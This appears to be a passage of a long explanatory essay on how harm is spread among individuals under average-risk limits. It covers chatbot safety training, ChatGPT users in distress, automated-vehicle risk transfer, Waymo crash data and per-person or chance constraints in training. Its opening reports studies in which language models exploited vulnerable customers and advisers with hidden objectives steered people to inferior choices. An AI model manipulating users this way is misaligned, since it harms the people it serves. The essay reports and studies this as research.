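Jiang and colleagues found targeting in 12 of the 15 models. GPT-5.4-mini exploited customers under financial strain less often than matched customers, and GPT-6.1-sol promoted the business's goal in no more than 2.1 per cent of replies. Where models did target people, exploitation was harder to detect in replies to vulnerable customers. The best detector classified 83 per cent of the test replies correctly, but among exploitative replies from the open models, it missed 15 to 29 per cent of those to vulnerable customers, depending on the vulnerability, compared with 8 to 16 per cent of those to matched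 customers. Replies to people in distress often mention their situation to comfort them, which may make exploitation harder to recognise.

The study used artificial customers and decisions, and it measured what the models wrote, not what anyone did in response. In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, which Jiang and colleagues describe, the odds that people chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold when advisers built on GPT-4o had a hidden objective, although people still rated the advisers as helpful. But another study, with 10,101 participants, found that how often a model tries to manipulate people does not reliably predict how well it succeeds. The targeting rates therefore can't be converted directly into rates of harm.

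### Safe responses that offset unsafe ones

The experiments described so far did not limit average harm. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examines models trained with such a limit using Safe RLHF, the method by Dai and colleagues that limits a chatbot's expected harm score. On the scale used here, unsafe responses score above zero, and responses that are safer than necessary score below it.

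Suppose a model's responses to two prompts get harm scores of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets an average limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation".

Their remedy is to count only the positive part of each cost, max(C, 0), where C is the cost of one response. In the example, the two costs become 0 and 5, and the average rises to 2.5. The average can then be zero only if the model has essentially no chance of giving an unsafe response to any prompt in the data. Training subtracts λ times this positive part from the reward. λ grows as long as unsafe responses remain, and it never falls because safe responses can no longer push the average below zero. In practice, the researchers capped λ to keep training under control.

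They compared the two methods on two small models. One cost model served both to train them and to measure the average cost and share of safe outputs. GPT-4 separately judged responses, mostly to other sets of prompts:

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe outputs, cost model | Safe outputs, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B, average constraint | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
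| Llama3.2-3B, rectified cost | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, average constraint | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, rectified cost | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |

When only the average cost was constrained, Llama3.2-3B stayed well below its limit of zero, yet 23.26 per cent of its outputs were unsafe. If those outputs had an average cost of 5, for instance, the safe ones would have averaged about −10.5. Rectifying the cost, which means counting negative costs as zero, reduced the unsafe share to 8.54 per cent. This did not guarantee a safe response to every prompt. Helpfulness, as measured by the reward model, did not fall below its level before safety training.

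The rectified method also reached lower average costs, so part of the improvement may have come from making the models safer overall. The comparison is closer for Alpaca-7B, whose two average costs differed by only 1.35. Its share of safe outputs rose by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 14.7 for Llama3.2-3B. To isolate the effect of compensation, researchers would have to compare models with the same average cost.

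The study measured safety by prompt and did not link prompts to people. Many users might each receive a few unsafe responses if these were scattered across topics that everyone raises, but a small group could receive most of them if they clustered around topics such as self-harm. A model that is safe on 91 per cent of prompts could therefore be unsafe on nearly every prompt from one person.

This kind of compensation also depends on negative costs, which deaths cannot have. If the cost C is 1 for a death and 0 for survival, then max(C, 0) always equals C, so rectifying the cost changes nothing. For deaths, the limit would have to apply to conditional risk instead.

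### People in distress who use deployed assistants

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs that they might be planning or intending suicide. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so these shares amounted to 560,000 and 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. By October 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. If the share with signs of suicidal planning or intent had stayed the same, that group would have numbered about 1.35 million.

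None of these figures is a count of people whom ChatGPT harmed. Suppose that V users are vulnerable, and that each has a probability q of a bad outcome with the assistant and q₀ without it. The expected harm from the assistant is then V(q − q₀). OpenAI's estimates are of V only. The assistant could raise q above q₀ by encouraging people to harm themselves, or lower it below q₀ by leading enough of them to seek help.

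Even so, a small V can matter a great deal under an average budget. If an assistant with 800 million users caused one death per million users a year, and all 800 deaths occurred among the same 1.2 million people, their average added risk would be 1 in 1,500 a year, more than six times HSE's limit for the public. The death rate here is invented. The people in distress change from week to week, so the group would be larger over a year and the average risk within it lower.

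OpenAI has reported much more about how its models respond than about what happens to users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. In tests, the share of responses that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27 to 92 per cent for prompts about psychosis and from 77 to 91 per cent for prompts about suicide, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

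A newer test used long simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI said about 99 per cent of its newer models' responses followed its safety policies, up from 86 per cent for an earlier model, as Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported in October 2026. That average could mean that everyone got one bad response in a hundred, or that every response was bad in one conversation in a hundred. The second pattern would be far more dangerous for the person involved.

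Some of the worst reported cases followed long conversations. The Wall Street Journal, as cited by Digital Trends, counted at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting linked to extended use of ChatGPT in 2025. Some of these cases also involved other companies' models. At least 13 lawsuits allege harm from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. These links do not prove that a chatbot caused the deaths, and the people whose cases reach the news or the courts are not a representative sample of users.

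These cases suggest that heavy users may face more risk, and use is uneven. Teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, but some, fewer than 2 per cent, use it for more than three hours without a break, according to OpenAI figures in The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. Long use is not harm in itself. To find out whether harm is concentrated in a few people, researchers would need to follow the same users over time and compare them with similar people who use chatbots less or not at all.

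An assistant that can recognise vulnerable people could also use that ability to protect them. OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers is supposed to alert parents to conversations about suicide or self-harm. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology, found that alerts for its test accounts came late or not at all. In its tests, only accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics triggered any alerts. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active.

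*We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) argues that outside researchers have little data to settle such questions, partly because the companies don't share it. It also reports anecdotal evidence that people with no earlier mental health condition have developed delusions while using chatbots. If so, safeguards that cover only users with a known condition would miss some of the people at risk.

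## How do automated vehicles distribute risk among road users?

An automated vehicle can protect its passengers by exposing other people to more risk, and its overall crash rate won't show whether it does. Per mile driven, Waymo's driverless taxis in American cities have so far had far fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists than human drivers would be expected to have. But there have been too few of these crashes to show whether a smaller group, such as wheelchair users, is worse off.

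### Positive risk balance and risk transfer

The usual test for automated vehicles is "positive risk balance", which requires them to cause less harm than human drivers would in comparable conditions. An ethics commission of Germany's transport ministry adopted the test in 2017, holding that licensing them is justified only if they promise to reduce harm at least somewhat. Koopman and Widen (2024) report in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that German carmakers in particular have relied on the test since then.

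Like a budget on average risk, the test adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. Koopman, a specialist in vehicle safety, and Widen, a legal scholar, quote the researcher Goodall on a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. If human drivers killed 4,000 occupants and 1,000 pedestrians a year, total deaths would fall by 18 per cent, from 5,000 to 4,100, while pedestrian deaths would rise by 10 per cent.

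Koopman and Widen use the term "risk transfer" for cases where harm to some distinguishable group rises above what human drivers would cause, even though total harm falls. The group might be road workers, children, disabled people or people with darker skin. In their most extreme example, deaths fall by half but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They conclude that reducing total harm, known as a positive risk balance, is necessary but not sufficient, and that manufacturers should also minimise or eliminate risk transfer. In 2020 a European Commission expert group went further, recommending that no category of road user should face more risk than before and that vehicles should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities.

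The main reply to concerns about risk transfer is that delaying automated vehicles also kills people. Koopman and Widen attribute to Kalra and Groves (2017) the view that regulators should allow the vehicles as soon as they reduce total deaths, even by 10 per cent. In Goodall's example, holding the vehicles back would save 100 pedestrians, but 1,000 occupants would die. Koopman and Widen answer that people will object to a recurring pattern of deaths that a manufacturer could have prevented at reasonable cost. Their answer is persuasive where a fix exists. Where protecting pedestrians would unavoidably kill more occupants, it is only a prediction about public opinion, and Koopman and Widen accept that avoiding risk transfer may limit the technology's benefits.

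A ban on risk transfer restricts each group's risk relative to its risk from human drivers, whereas HSE's limits on individual risk are fixed ceilings. A pedestrian's risk could double and remain below HSE's ceiling, or fall by half and remain above it.

The comparison with human drivers can mislead in another way, which Koopman and Widen call risk subsidy. Suppose a new car has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, and the braking prevents more crashes than the automated driving adds. The car will then have a better safety record than the average car on the road, although it would be safer still with a human driver.

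### A planner that counts everyone's risk

Automated vehicles shift risk among road users partly through the trajectory planner, the software that repeatedly chooses a vehicle's path and speed. When a car overtakes a cyclist, moving further out gives the cyclist more room but may bring the car closer to oncoming traffic. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes an early planner that makes such trade-offs explicit.

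The planner first generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk that each one creates for every road user nearby. Risk is p × H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. To estimate p, a neural network predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. H comes from a statistical model of serious injuries in American crash records, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The model excludes age and gender by design.

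One input to H is the change in speed that each party would undergo:

Δv for A = [mass of B / (mass of A + mass of B)] × relative speed of A and B

If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by 94 per cent of their relative speed and the car's by only 6 per cent. The collision therefore counts as far more harmful to the cyclist. The planner takes the highest value that p × H reaches during a trajectory as the trajectory's risk to that person. It doesn't add the values because the chances of colliding with the same person at successive moments are not independent.

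Next, the planner sorts the trajectories by whether they meet its requirements, one of which is a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the maximum, for instance, the car stays behind them. The planner may exceed the maximum only when no acceptable trajectory is available, and it then considers only risk, not comfort or progress.

Otherwise, it chooses the trajectory with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and progress, and then starts again at the next time step. The cost of risk is:

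J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

Each w is a weight that the designer chooses. The terms represent four of the planner's five ethical principles, and the fifth is the maximum acceptable risk:

| Principle | How it enters the planner |
|---|---|
| Least overall risk | J_B is the average risk over all n road users |
| Equal treatment | J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users |
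| Priority for the worst-off | J_M is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1 |
| Responsibility | J_R is the sum of each person's risk times their responsibility for it (from 0 to just under 1), divided by n |
| Maximum acceptable risk | A threshold that the planner applies before it compares costs |

The responsibility term makes the planner give less weight to risks that people create themselves, for example by breaking traffic rules. Drivers of motor vehicles always carry a little responsibility because their vehicles are heavy. Geisslinger and colleagues did not want the planner to ever gain by endangering a responsible person for no benefit. Preventing this requires dividing J_R by n, as in the table, although their printed formula omits the division. They concede that the planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who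 runs into the road to escape an attacker.

The equality term can have an unwelcome effect. Suppose that three trajectories are equally comfortable and quick, and that their worst possible harm is the same. Nobody is responsible for the risk, and the figures are risks per million:

| Trajectory | Occupant's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference | Average plus difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
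| Close pass | 1 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Wide pass | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Wider pass | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

A planner that protects only its occupant chooses the close pass, as does one that minimises average risk. A planner that gives equal weight to average risk and to the difference between the occupant's and cyclist's risks chooses the wider pass, which is more dangerous for the occupant than the wide pass and no safer for the cyclist. More generally, these two terms reward raising the safest person's risk towards everyone else's whenever the weight on differences in risk is more than half the weight on average risk.

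A maximum risk of 8 in a million avoids this problem because it rules out the close pass, and minimising average risk then selects the wide pass. But the maximum applies to one manoeuvre at a time, so it doesn't limit the risk somebody accumulates from many vehicles over a year. Geisslinger and colleagues did not propose a value for the maximum, and said the value and the weights should come from social consensus.

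### What the simulations showed

Geisslinger and colleagues gave their planner's principles equal weight and tested it in 2,000 simulated scenarios on city streets, rural roads and motorways. They took some scenarios from recorded traffic and designed others to be dangerous. They compared the planner with a "selfish" planner that minimised only its own vehicle's risk and a "standard" planner that ignored risk.

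Most risks were close to zero, so they compared the 100 highest values for each class of road user:

- **The automated vehicle:** its risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, though slightly higher under the ethical one.
- **Other road users as a whole:** their risk was significantly lower under the ethical planner.
- **Pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users:** they gained most, and their gain was larger than the vehicle's loss. They still bore more risk than the other classes, because a collision harms them more.

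The simulated crashes gave weaker support, because harm to people outside the vehicle was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attributed this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. They also could not test the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the vehicle.

Kirchmair and Paulo criticised the planner in 2023, in the journal that had published it. They argued that it used some ethical principles out of context and that its principles could conflict in some scenarios. The cyclist example shows such a conflict, because the trajectory with the lowest average risk also distributes risk most unequally.

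### Risk from another driver's point of view

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, February 2026) raised a different objection. Geisslinger's planner estimates everybody's risk using only its own uncertainty about what others will do, but other people are also uncertain about the automated vehicle. If the vehicle overtakes a car through the driver's blind spot, the planner may have no uncertainty about the vehicle's path while the other driver has no idea that it is there.

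Tolksdorf and colleagues also claim that the earlier planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. That is too strong, since its harm model takes account of mass and of whether people are protected. What their own planner adds is an estimate of how predictable the vehicle is to others. It can minimise one of three costs:

- **Egoistic:** risk from the automated vehicle's perspective.
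- **Altruistic:** risk from the other road users' perspectives, averaged over all of them.
- **Collective:** the average of the egoistic and altruistic costs.

They tested these cost functions in 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where traffic merged and 65 from recordings of an American highway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic cost function and three times with each of the others, assuming in turn that other road users had low, moderate and high uncertainty about the vehicle.

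Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner reduced other road users' risk cost by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the vehicle's own by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic vehicle turned ahead of an approaching car, while the collective one waited. At the T-junctions, the collective vehicle covered only about 1 per cent less distance on average in the simulated time. The altruistic planner had the worst overall result, because it put its own vehicle at significant risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did.

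The collective vehicle was not always more cautious. In merging traffic, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the researchers assumed that others could predict its movements well, but slowed down and took a larger gap when they assumed more uncertainty. The researchers set the level of uncertainty by hand because models that estimate it are at an early stage. A real vehicle would have to estimate it, and an underestimate could make the vehicle take too much risk.

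The percentages describe a modelled cost, not injuries or collisions. As in the earlier study, the other road users did not react to the vehicle, so the simulations can't show whether driving more predictably would have prevented crashes. The results also don't separate pedestrians and cyclists from cars. The altruistic and collective costs are averages over other road users, so a planner could lower either while raising the risk to a particular cyclist.

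### What fleet data show

Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Through March 2026, its driverless cars had covered more than 220 million miles, according to EVwire. For that period, Waymo published the percentage reduction in each type of injury crash and the number of crashes avoided, from which the underlying counts follow:

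| Crashes with injuries to | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 82 | 6 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclists | 57 | 9 | 84% | 70–93% |
| Motorcyclists | 38 | 6 | 84% | 66–94% |
| Anyone | 862 | 155 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals in the table come from a standard formula for counts of rare events, and are somewhat too narrow because they treat the human estimate as exact. Waymo's own charts show 95 per cent intervals for crashes per million miles. Waymo later reported reductions of 93 per cent for pedestrians (87 crashes avoided) and 86 per cent for cyclists (56 avoided). The total number of injury crashes avoided had risen from 707 to 841, which suggests a total of about 260 million miles driven if the number of crashes avoided per mile stayed the same.

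Even at the cautious end of each interval, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists each had at least 66 per cent fewer injury crashes with Waymo's cars than expected with human drivers. Their injury crashes also fell by a larger proportion than other people's, as these three groups were involved in about 14 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with an expected 21 per cent or so for human drivers. So there is no sign that Waymo's cars have moved risk from occupants to any of these groups as a whole.

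A group's share of crashes can rise while its crash rate falls, if other groups' rates fall faster, so shares alone would be poor evidence of risk transfer. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) makes the same point about types of crash, and reports that Waymo's largest reduction over 56.7 million miles was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

Smaller groups could still be worse off. Suppose wheelchair users would have been injured in 1 per cent of the 82 pedestrian crashes expected with human drivers, or slightly less than one crash. If all six of Waymo's pedestrian crashes had injured wheelchair users, their crash rate would have been about seven times the rate with human drivers, even though total pedestrian crashes were 93 per cent lower. Recording whether each victim used a wheelchair would reveal a pattern that extreme, but not a smaller one. If wheelchair users' risk had doubled,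 there would have been about a 20 per cent chance that no crash injured one.

Deaths are rarer still. Koopman and Widen give an American average of about one death per 74 million miles, or about three deaths over 220 million miles. Comparing deaths by type of road user would need far more driving. Figures per mile also don't show how often any one person encounters the cars, so converting them into individual risk requires knowing who walks and cycles where the cars operate.

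These results come from one company's analysis of its own fleet. Insurance claims provide another check, though researchers again relied on data from Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population, and 90 per cent fewer than recent cars with modern driver-assistance systems. Better equipment alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but these totals do not separate pedestrians from people in cars.

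### What the rules require

Great Britain plans to require an overall improvement in safety and some protection for particular groups, with no numerical limit for either. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles that aims to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. A fleet could achieve both aims overall while making one group worse off.

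The draft statement in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) addresses this gap. Its sixth principle is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all", which includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The seventh is that they should interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk in a collision. Ministers would have to give these principles particular consideration when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and would report each year on whether the fleet was consistent with them.

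How much protection this gives depends on the meaning of "disproportionate", which the draft does not define. The Department for Transport explains that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group, which seems to rule out Goodall's 100 extra pedestrian deaths. But the principle itself could permit them if somebody judged them proportionate to the 1,000 occupants saved. Clinch and Chamberlayne describe other objections from their law firm in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*. The firm wanted a duty to take active steps to minimise risk, whereas the draft says only that vehicles should "seek to" do so. It also thought that being "considerate around" vulnerable people was a weaker requirement than careful and competent driving.

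The department rejected a numerical target, mainly because British fleets will be too small at first to show whether they have met one. Small fleets also make it hard to tell whether a particular group, such as pedestrians, faces more risk. With the American rate for human drivers as the baseline, a fleet would need to drive about 100 million miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 50 per cent rise in pedestrian injury crashes. Until a fleet has driven that far, regulators would have to rely mostly on simulations, track tests and observed driving. The draft also sets no ceiling on any one person's yearly risk, although HSE sets one for other hazards.

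The consultation closed on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026), by the trade association techUK, reports that the department will now analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect. techUK supports the decision to base the principles on driving behaviour instead of numerical targets and wants regulators to apply them flexibly.

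Elsewhere, the main standards are more general. A draft United Nations regulation, which could take effect in early 2027, would require automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and free from unreasonable risk. "Absence of unreasonable risk" was also the prevailing criterion in the United States and the European Union when Koopman and Widen wrote in 2024. American manufacturers certified their own compliance with federal vehicle standards and could release a vehicle without a regulator's approval. The German and European ethics reports address the distribution of risk more directly, but they only make recommendations.

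## How can a limit for each person be written into training?

The designer can apply the cost limit to each person separately instead of to the average. Let z stand for everything the system knows about a person and their situation when an episode begins, and let C(z) be the expected total cost of the episode under the current policy, given z. The two constraints are then:

averaged: average of C(z) over all z ≤ d

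for every person: C(z) ≤ d for every z

The second constraint still averages over chance events within an episode, but not over people. Any policy that satisfies it also satisfies the averaged constraint with the same d, but the reverse is often false. It is more lenient than a constraint that must hold with certainty, like three of the seven standard constraints that Wachi and colleagues compare. If the only cost is 1 for a death, requiring the cost to stay below 1 with certainty would forbid any risk of death, which is a requirement no car could meet.

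In the earlier example with groups A and B, the average budget was 2 in a million. Setting d, the limit for each person, to that figure would produce the equal-risk solution, which gave up 59 per cent of the benefit. If the designer instead set d to HSE's 1 in 10,000 and dropped the average budget, the policy could treat everyone in A and half of B boldly, and expected deaths would rise from 2 a year to about 11. Capping each person's risk at 1 in 10,000 without raising expected deaths requires both constraints.

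### A price of risk for each starting state

With an averaged constraint, training uses one multiplier λ, which sets the same price of risk for everybody. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, gave each starting state its own multiplier, λ(z). There can be infinitely many starting states, so a neural network learns to predict the multiplier from the state. Training repeats four steps:

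1. The policy (the "actor") acts in a simulation, and the algorithm stores each state, action, reward and cost.
2. Other networks (the "critics") learn from these records to predict the future reward and future cost of each action.
3. The algorithm shifts the policy towards actions for which the predicted reward minus λ(z) times the predicted cost is higher.
4. The algorithm raises λ(z) where the predicted cost is above d, and lowers it towards zero where the predicted cost is below d.

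Step 4 happens less often than step 3, which makes training more stable. The network also outputs a multiplier for each state the system passes through later in the episode.

The example with groups A and B shows what separate multipliers do. When the policy has both an average budget and a cap of 1 in 10,000 per person, the penalty for one expected death is 100,000 units of benefit in A and 250,000 in B. The extra 150,000 comes from B's cap. With a penalty of 250,000, bold and cautious treatment are equally good for someone in B, so the policy can treat half of the group boldly and the other half cautiously.

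### Cases that no policy can make safe

Some starting states are dangerous whatever the system does. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a car that approaches a fixed obstacle and can slow down by at most 5 metres per second every second. At a speed of v metres per second, it needs v²/10 metres to stop. A car travelling at 10 metres per second therefore needs 10 metres, so if it starts 8 metres away it will crash under any policy. At 5 metres per second it needs only 2.5 metres, so it can stop in time.

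They trained a policy on this task with the averaged constraint, rewarding it for braking as little as possible. Every training run began from a state in which the car could still stop in time. They then tested the policy from about 10,000 combinations of speed and distance. The starts where it avoided a crash did not closely match the starts where a crash was avoidable, and the single multiplier did not show which were which.

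Separate multipliers do give such a sign, because λ(z) keeps growing when no policy can bring the case within the limit. If the car is already too close to stop in time, the predicted cost stays above d under every policy, so step 4 raises λ(z) each time. If the car could stop in time but the policy brakes too late, λ(z) rises until the policy brakes earlier, and then settles. If the limit doesn't affect the policy's choice, λ(z) falls to zero.

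The designer has to decide how large a multiplier counts as "growing without limit". Ma and colleagues used a threshold of 2 in their obstacle tests, based on the relative sizes of the reward and cost gradients. A large multiplier can also mean that the policy has not yet learned a safe response, or that the critic overestimates the cost. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that training can oscillate and is sensitive to how the multiplier network is updated.

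Rare cases are also difficult, because the training loop weights each starting state by how often it occurs. Ma and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the ideal solution, since any constraint with a positive weight still applies. But with limited data, a person whose situation occurs once in a million episodes will barely affect the network. Their multiplier will mostly reflect those of people the system treats as similar, who may face much less risk.

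### Results in simulation

Ma and colleagues tested the method on two tasks in which a simulated robot collected bonuses while avoiding obstacles. The limit allowed at most 10 per cent of the robot's actions to be dangerous. In 100 test episodes of each task, their method exceeded the limit 3 times on one task and 8 times on the other. Three methods with averaged constraints exceeded it between 47 and 77 times.

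Most of those methods also missed the limit on average, which makes the comparison less informative. One method met the limit on average in one task, where 9.8 per cent of its actions were dangerous, but 47 of its 100 episodes still exceeded the limit. In the same task, the method with separate multipliers averaged 6.1 per cent dangerous actions and earned about a third less reward, so some of its advantage came from being more cautious overall.

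In three easier tasks with a speed limit, the new method met the limit and earned the highest average reward. This doesn't show that a stricter limit raises reward, because the method used a different underlying learning algorithm from the methods it was compared with. Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that their method earns at least as much reward as one with an averaged constraint, under assumptions they concede may be strong. That result can't hold in general, because when every starting state can be made safe, each policy that satisfies the strict constraint also satisfies the averaged one. The averaged constraint therefore allows at least as many policies.

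### What a service can do with an unsafe case

In an unsafe case, the method continues by default with the safest policy it has found. In one test, moving blocks closed in on the robot and its multiplier rose above the threshold. The robot turned round and waited, the blocks moved away, and the multiplier fell again. Waiting may be enough when the danger is temporary.

A service could also use a high multiplier as a reason to change what it offers the person:

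- **Refuse:** a driverless taxi could decline a trip that would end beside unlit roadworks.
- **Hand over to a human:** a chatbot could connect someone to a crisis counsellor, or a treatment system could refer a patient to a doctor.
- **Offer a restricted mode:** the taxi could drive more slowly, or the chatbot could give general information and no personal advice.

In training, options such as refusing service or handing over to a human are extra actions for the policy to choose from. If the designer treats refusal as harmless, every case counts as safe and no multiplier grows without limit. But refusal removes only the harm that the system itself would cause. Someone who is refused a taxi may walk home along the unlit road it would have taken, and someone whom a chatbot turns away may not seek help elsewhere. Handing over works only if a human is available in time and creates less risk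 than the system would. The service also has to act early, because none of these options helps a car that is already 8 metres from an obstacle.

### Allowing a fraction of exceptions

A limit that must hold in every case can be hard to train for, and a single error in estimating risk can break it. A chance constraint is looser because it lets C(z) exceed a threshold τ for at most a share α of people.

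*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that an average limit cannot replace such a constraint. Suppose the average harm must be at most μ, and τ is a higher threshold. For any share α below μ/τ, that share of cases can have a harm just above τ while all other cases have none. The average is then just above α × τ, which is still within μ. With an average limit of 1 in a million and a threshold of 1 in 10,000, almost 1 per cent of people could be over the threshold, or nearly 10,000 in a population of a million.

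Entesari and Fazlyab applied the chance constraint to fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model further for a new task. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's earlier safety training, especially if the new data contain harmful examples. Entesari and Fazlyab took 5,000 prompts paired with safe responses and measured how far the log-probability of each response fell during fine-tuning. The constraint allowed a fall of more than 0.1, roughly a 10 per cent drop in the response's probability, for at most 5 per cent of the pairs.

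Gradient-based training can't use a simple count of violations, because the count stays the same under small changes to the model and then jumps. They therefore replaced the count with a smooth upper bound (in practice, a ramp). If x is the fall for one example, the ramp is:

φ(x) = max(1 + β(x − τ), 0)

The ramp equals 1 at the threshold, keeps rising above it, and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/β below it. It is never smaller than the true count, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so if its average is at most α, the share of violations is too. At each training step, the algorithm checks whether the ordinary update would raise this average too fast and, if so, makes the smallest correction that prevents it. The guarantee assumes exact calculations, but real training estimates the average from small batches, so it can overshoot the limit.

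In their main experiments, β was 10 and τ was 0.1, so the ramp simplifies to max(10x, 0). The constraint therefore limited the average of x to 0.005, with negative values counted as zero, much like the rectified cost that Peng and colleagues used. It guarantees that at most 5 per cent of the examples exceed the threshold, but only by keeping the average very low.

The test was severe, since half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful. Another model judged the responses to 700 harmful prompts that were not in the training data. These are the results for models fine-tuned on school mathematics:

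| Model | Harmful responses: before / unprotected / constrained | Accuracy in mathematics: before / unprotected / constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% / 63.7% / 36.0% | 17.0% / 63.3% / 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% / 68.1% / 54.8% | 25.0% / 30.0% / 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% / 89.4% / 79.4% | 17.5% / 35.5% / 26.8% |

The constraint kept harmful responses close to their earlier level while the models still learned some mathematics. With a few rival defences, the models produced slightly fewer harmful responses but learned less. None of the seven rivals in the main comparison used the same method with an ordinary average limit, so the results don't isolate the effect of the chance constraint.

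The limit was also relative to each model's behaviour before fine-tuning, which was often bad. Between a third and four-fifths of responses to the harmful prompts were still harmful. For two of the three models, the researchers' preliminary safety training had increased this rate. A limit on individual risk would need an absolute threshold. It would also need to count people rather than examples, because the 5 per cent of examples that may get worse could all come from the same kind of user.

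### One thousand exceptions in a million

A chance constraint can permit the case it is supposed to prevent, even when it limits the share of people above a risk threshold. In the earlier example, 1,000 people out of a million bore all the risk, at 1 in 1,000 each. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and the constraint lets 0.1 per cent of people exceed it, that policy passes, because 0.1 per cent of a million is 1,000. It would pass even if all 1,000 were certain to die, because the constraint doesn't measure how far their risk exceeds the threshold. Adding the average budget would rule out that extreme but not the original case. To protect every one of a million people, the allowed share would have to be below 1 in a million, which is the same as a limit for every person.

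The smooth upper bound can do better than the exact count here, because it grows with the size of a violation. The result depends on how steep the ramp is. With β = 1/τ, as in the experiments, the ramp becomes a limit of 1 in 10 million on average risk, which rejects both the concentrated policy and an evenly spread policy that gives everyone a risk of 1 in a million. With a ramp twice as steep, the evenly spread policy scores zero and passes, while the concentrated one scores 1.9 per cent and fails.

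Tolerating exceptions makes auditing practical. If an auditor checked about 3,000 people at random and found nobody over the threshold, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the population were over it. The auditor would still need a reliable estimate of each person's risk, because a count of deaths reflects only the average.

### Limits on the worst outcomes

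Other methods concentrate on the most harmful outcomes. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares a chatbot with an earlier version of itself by sorting each one's responses by harm and comparing them rank by rank. The new version has "first-order stochastic dominance" in safety if, at every rank, its response is no more harmful than the earlier version's. Designers can weight some ranks more heavily. Equal weights give the ordinary average, and putting all the weight on the worst ranks gives CVaR.

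Chittepu and colleagues' training constraint is weaker than full dominance. It adds up the ranks where the new version is safer and ignores those where it is more harmful, so a large improvement in mild responses could satisfy the constraint even if severe responses became more harmful. They report that such increases in harm typically shrank towards zero by the end of training.

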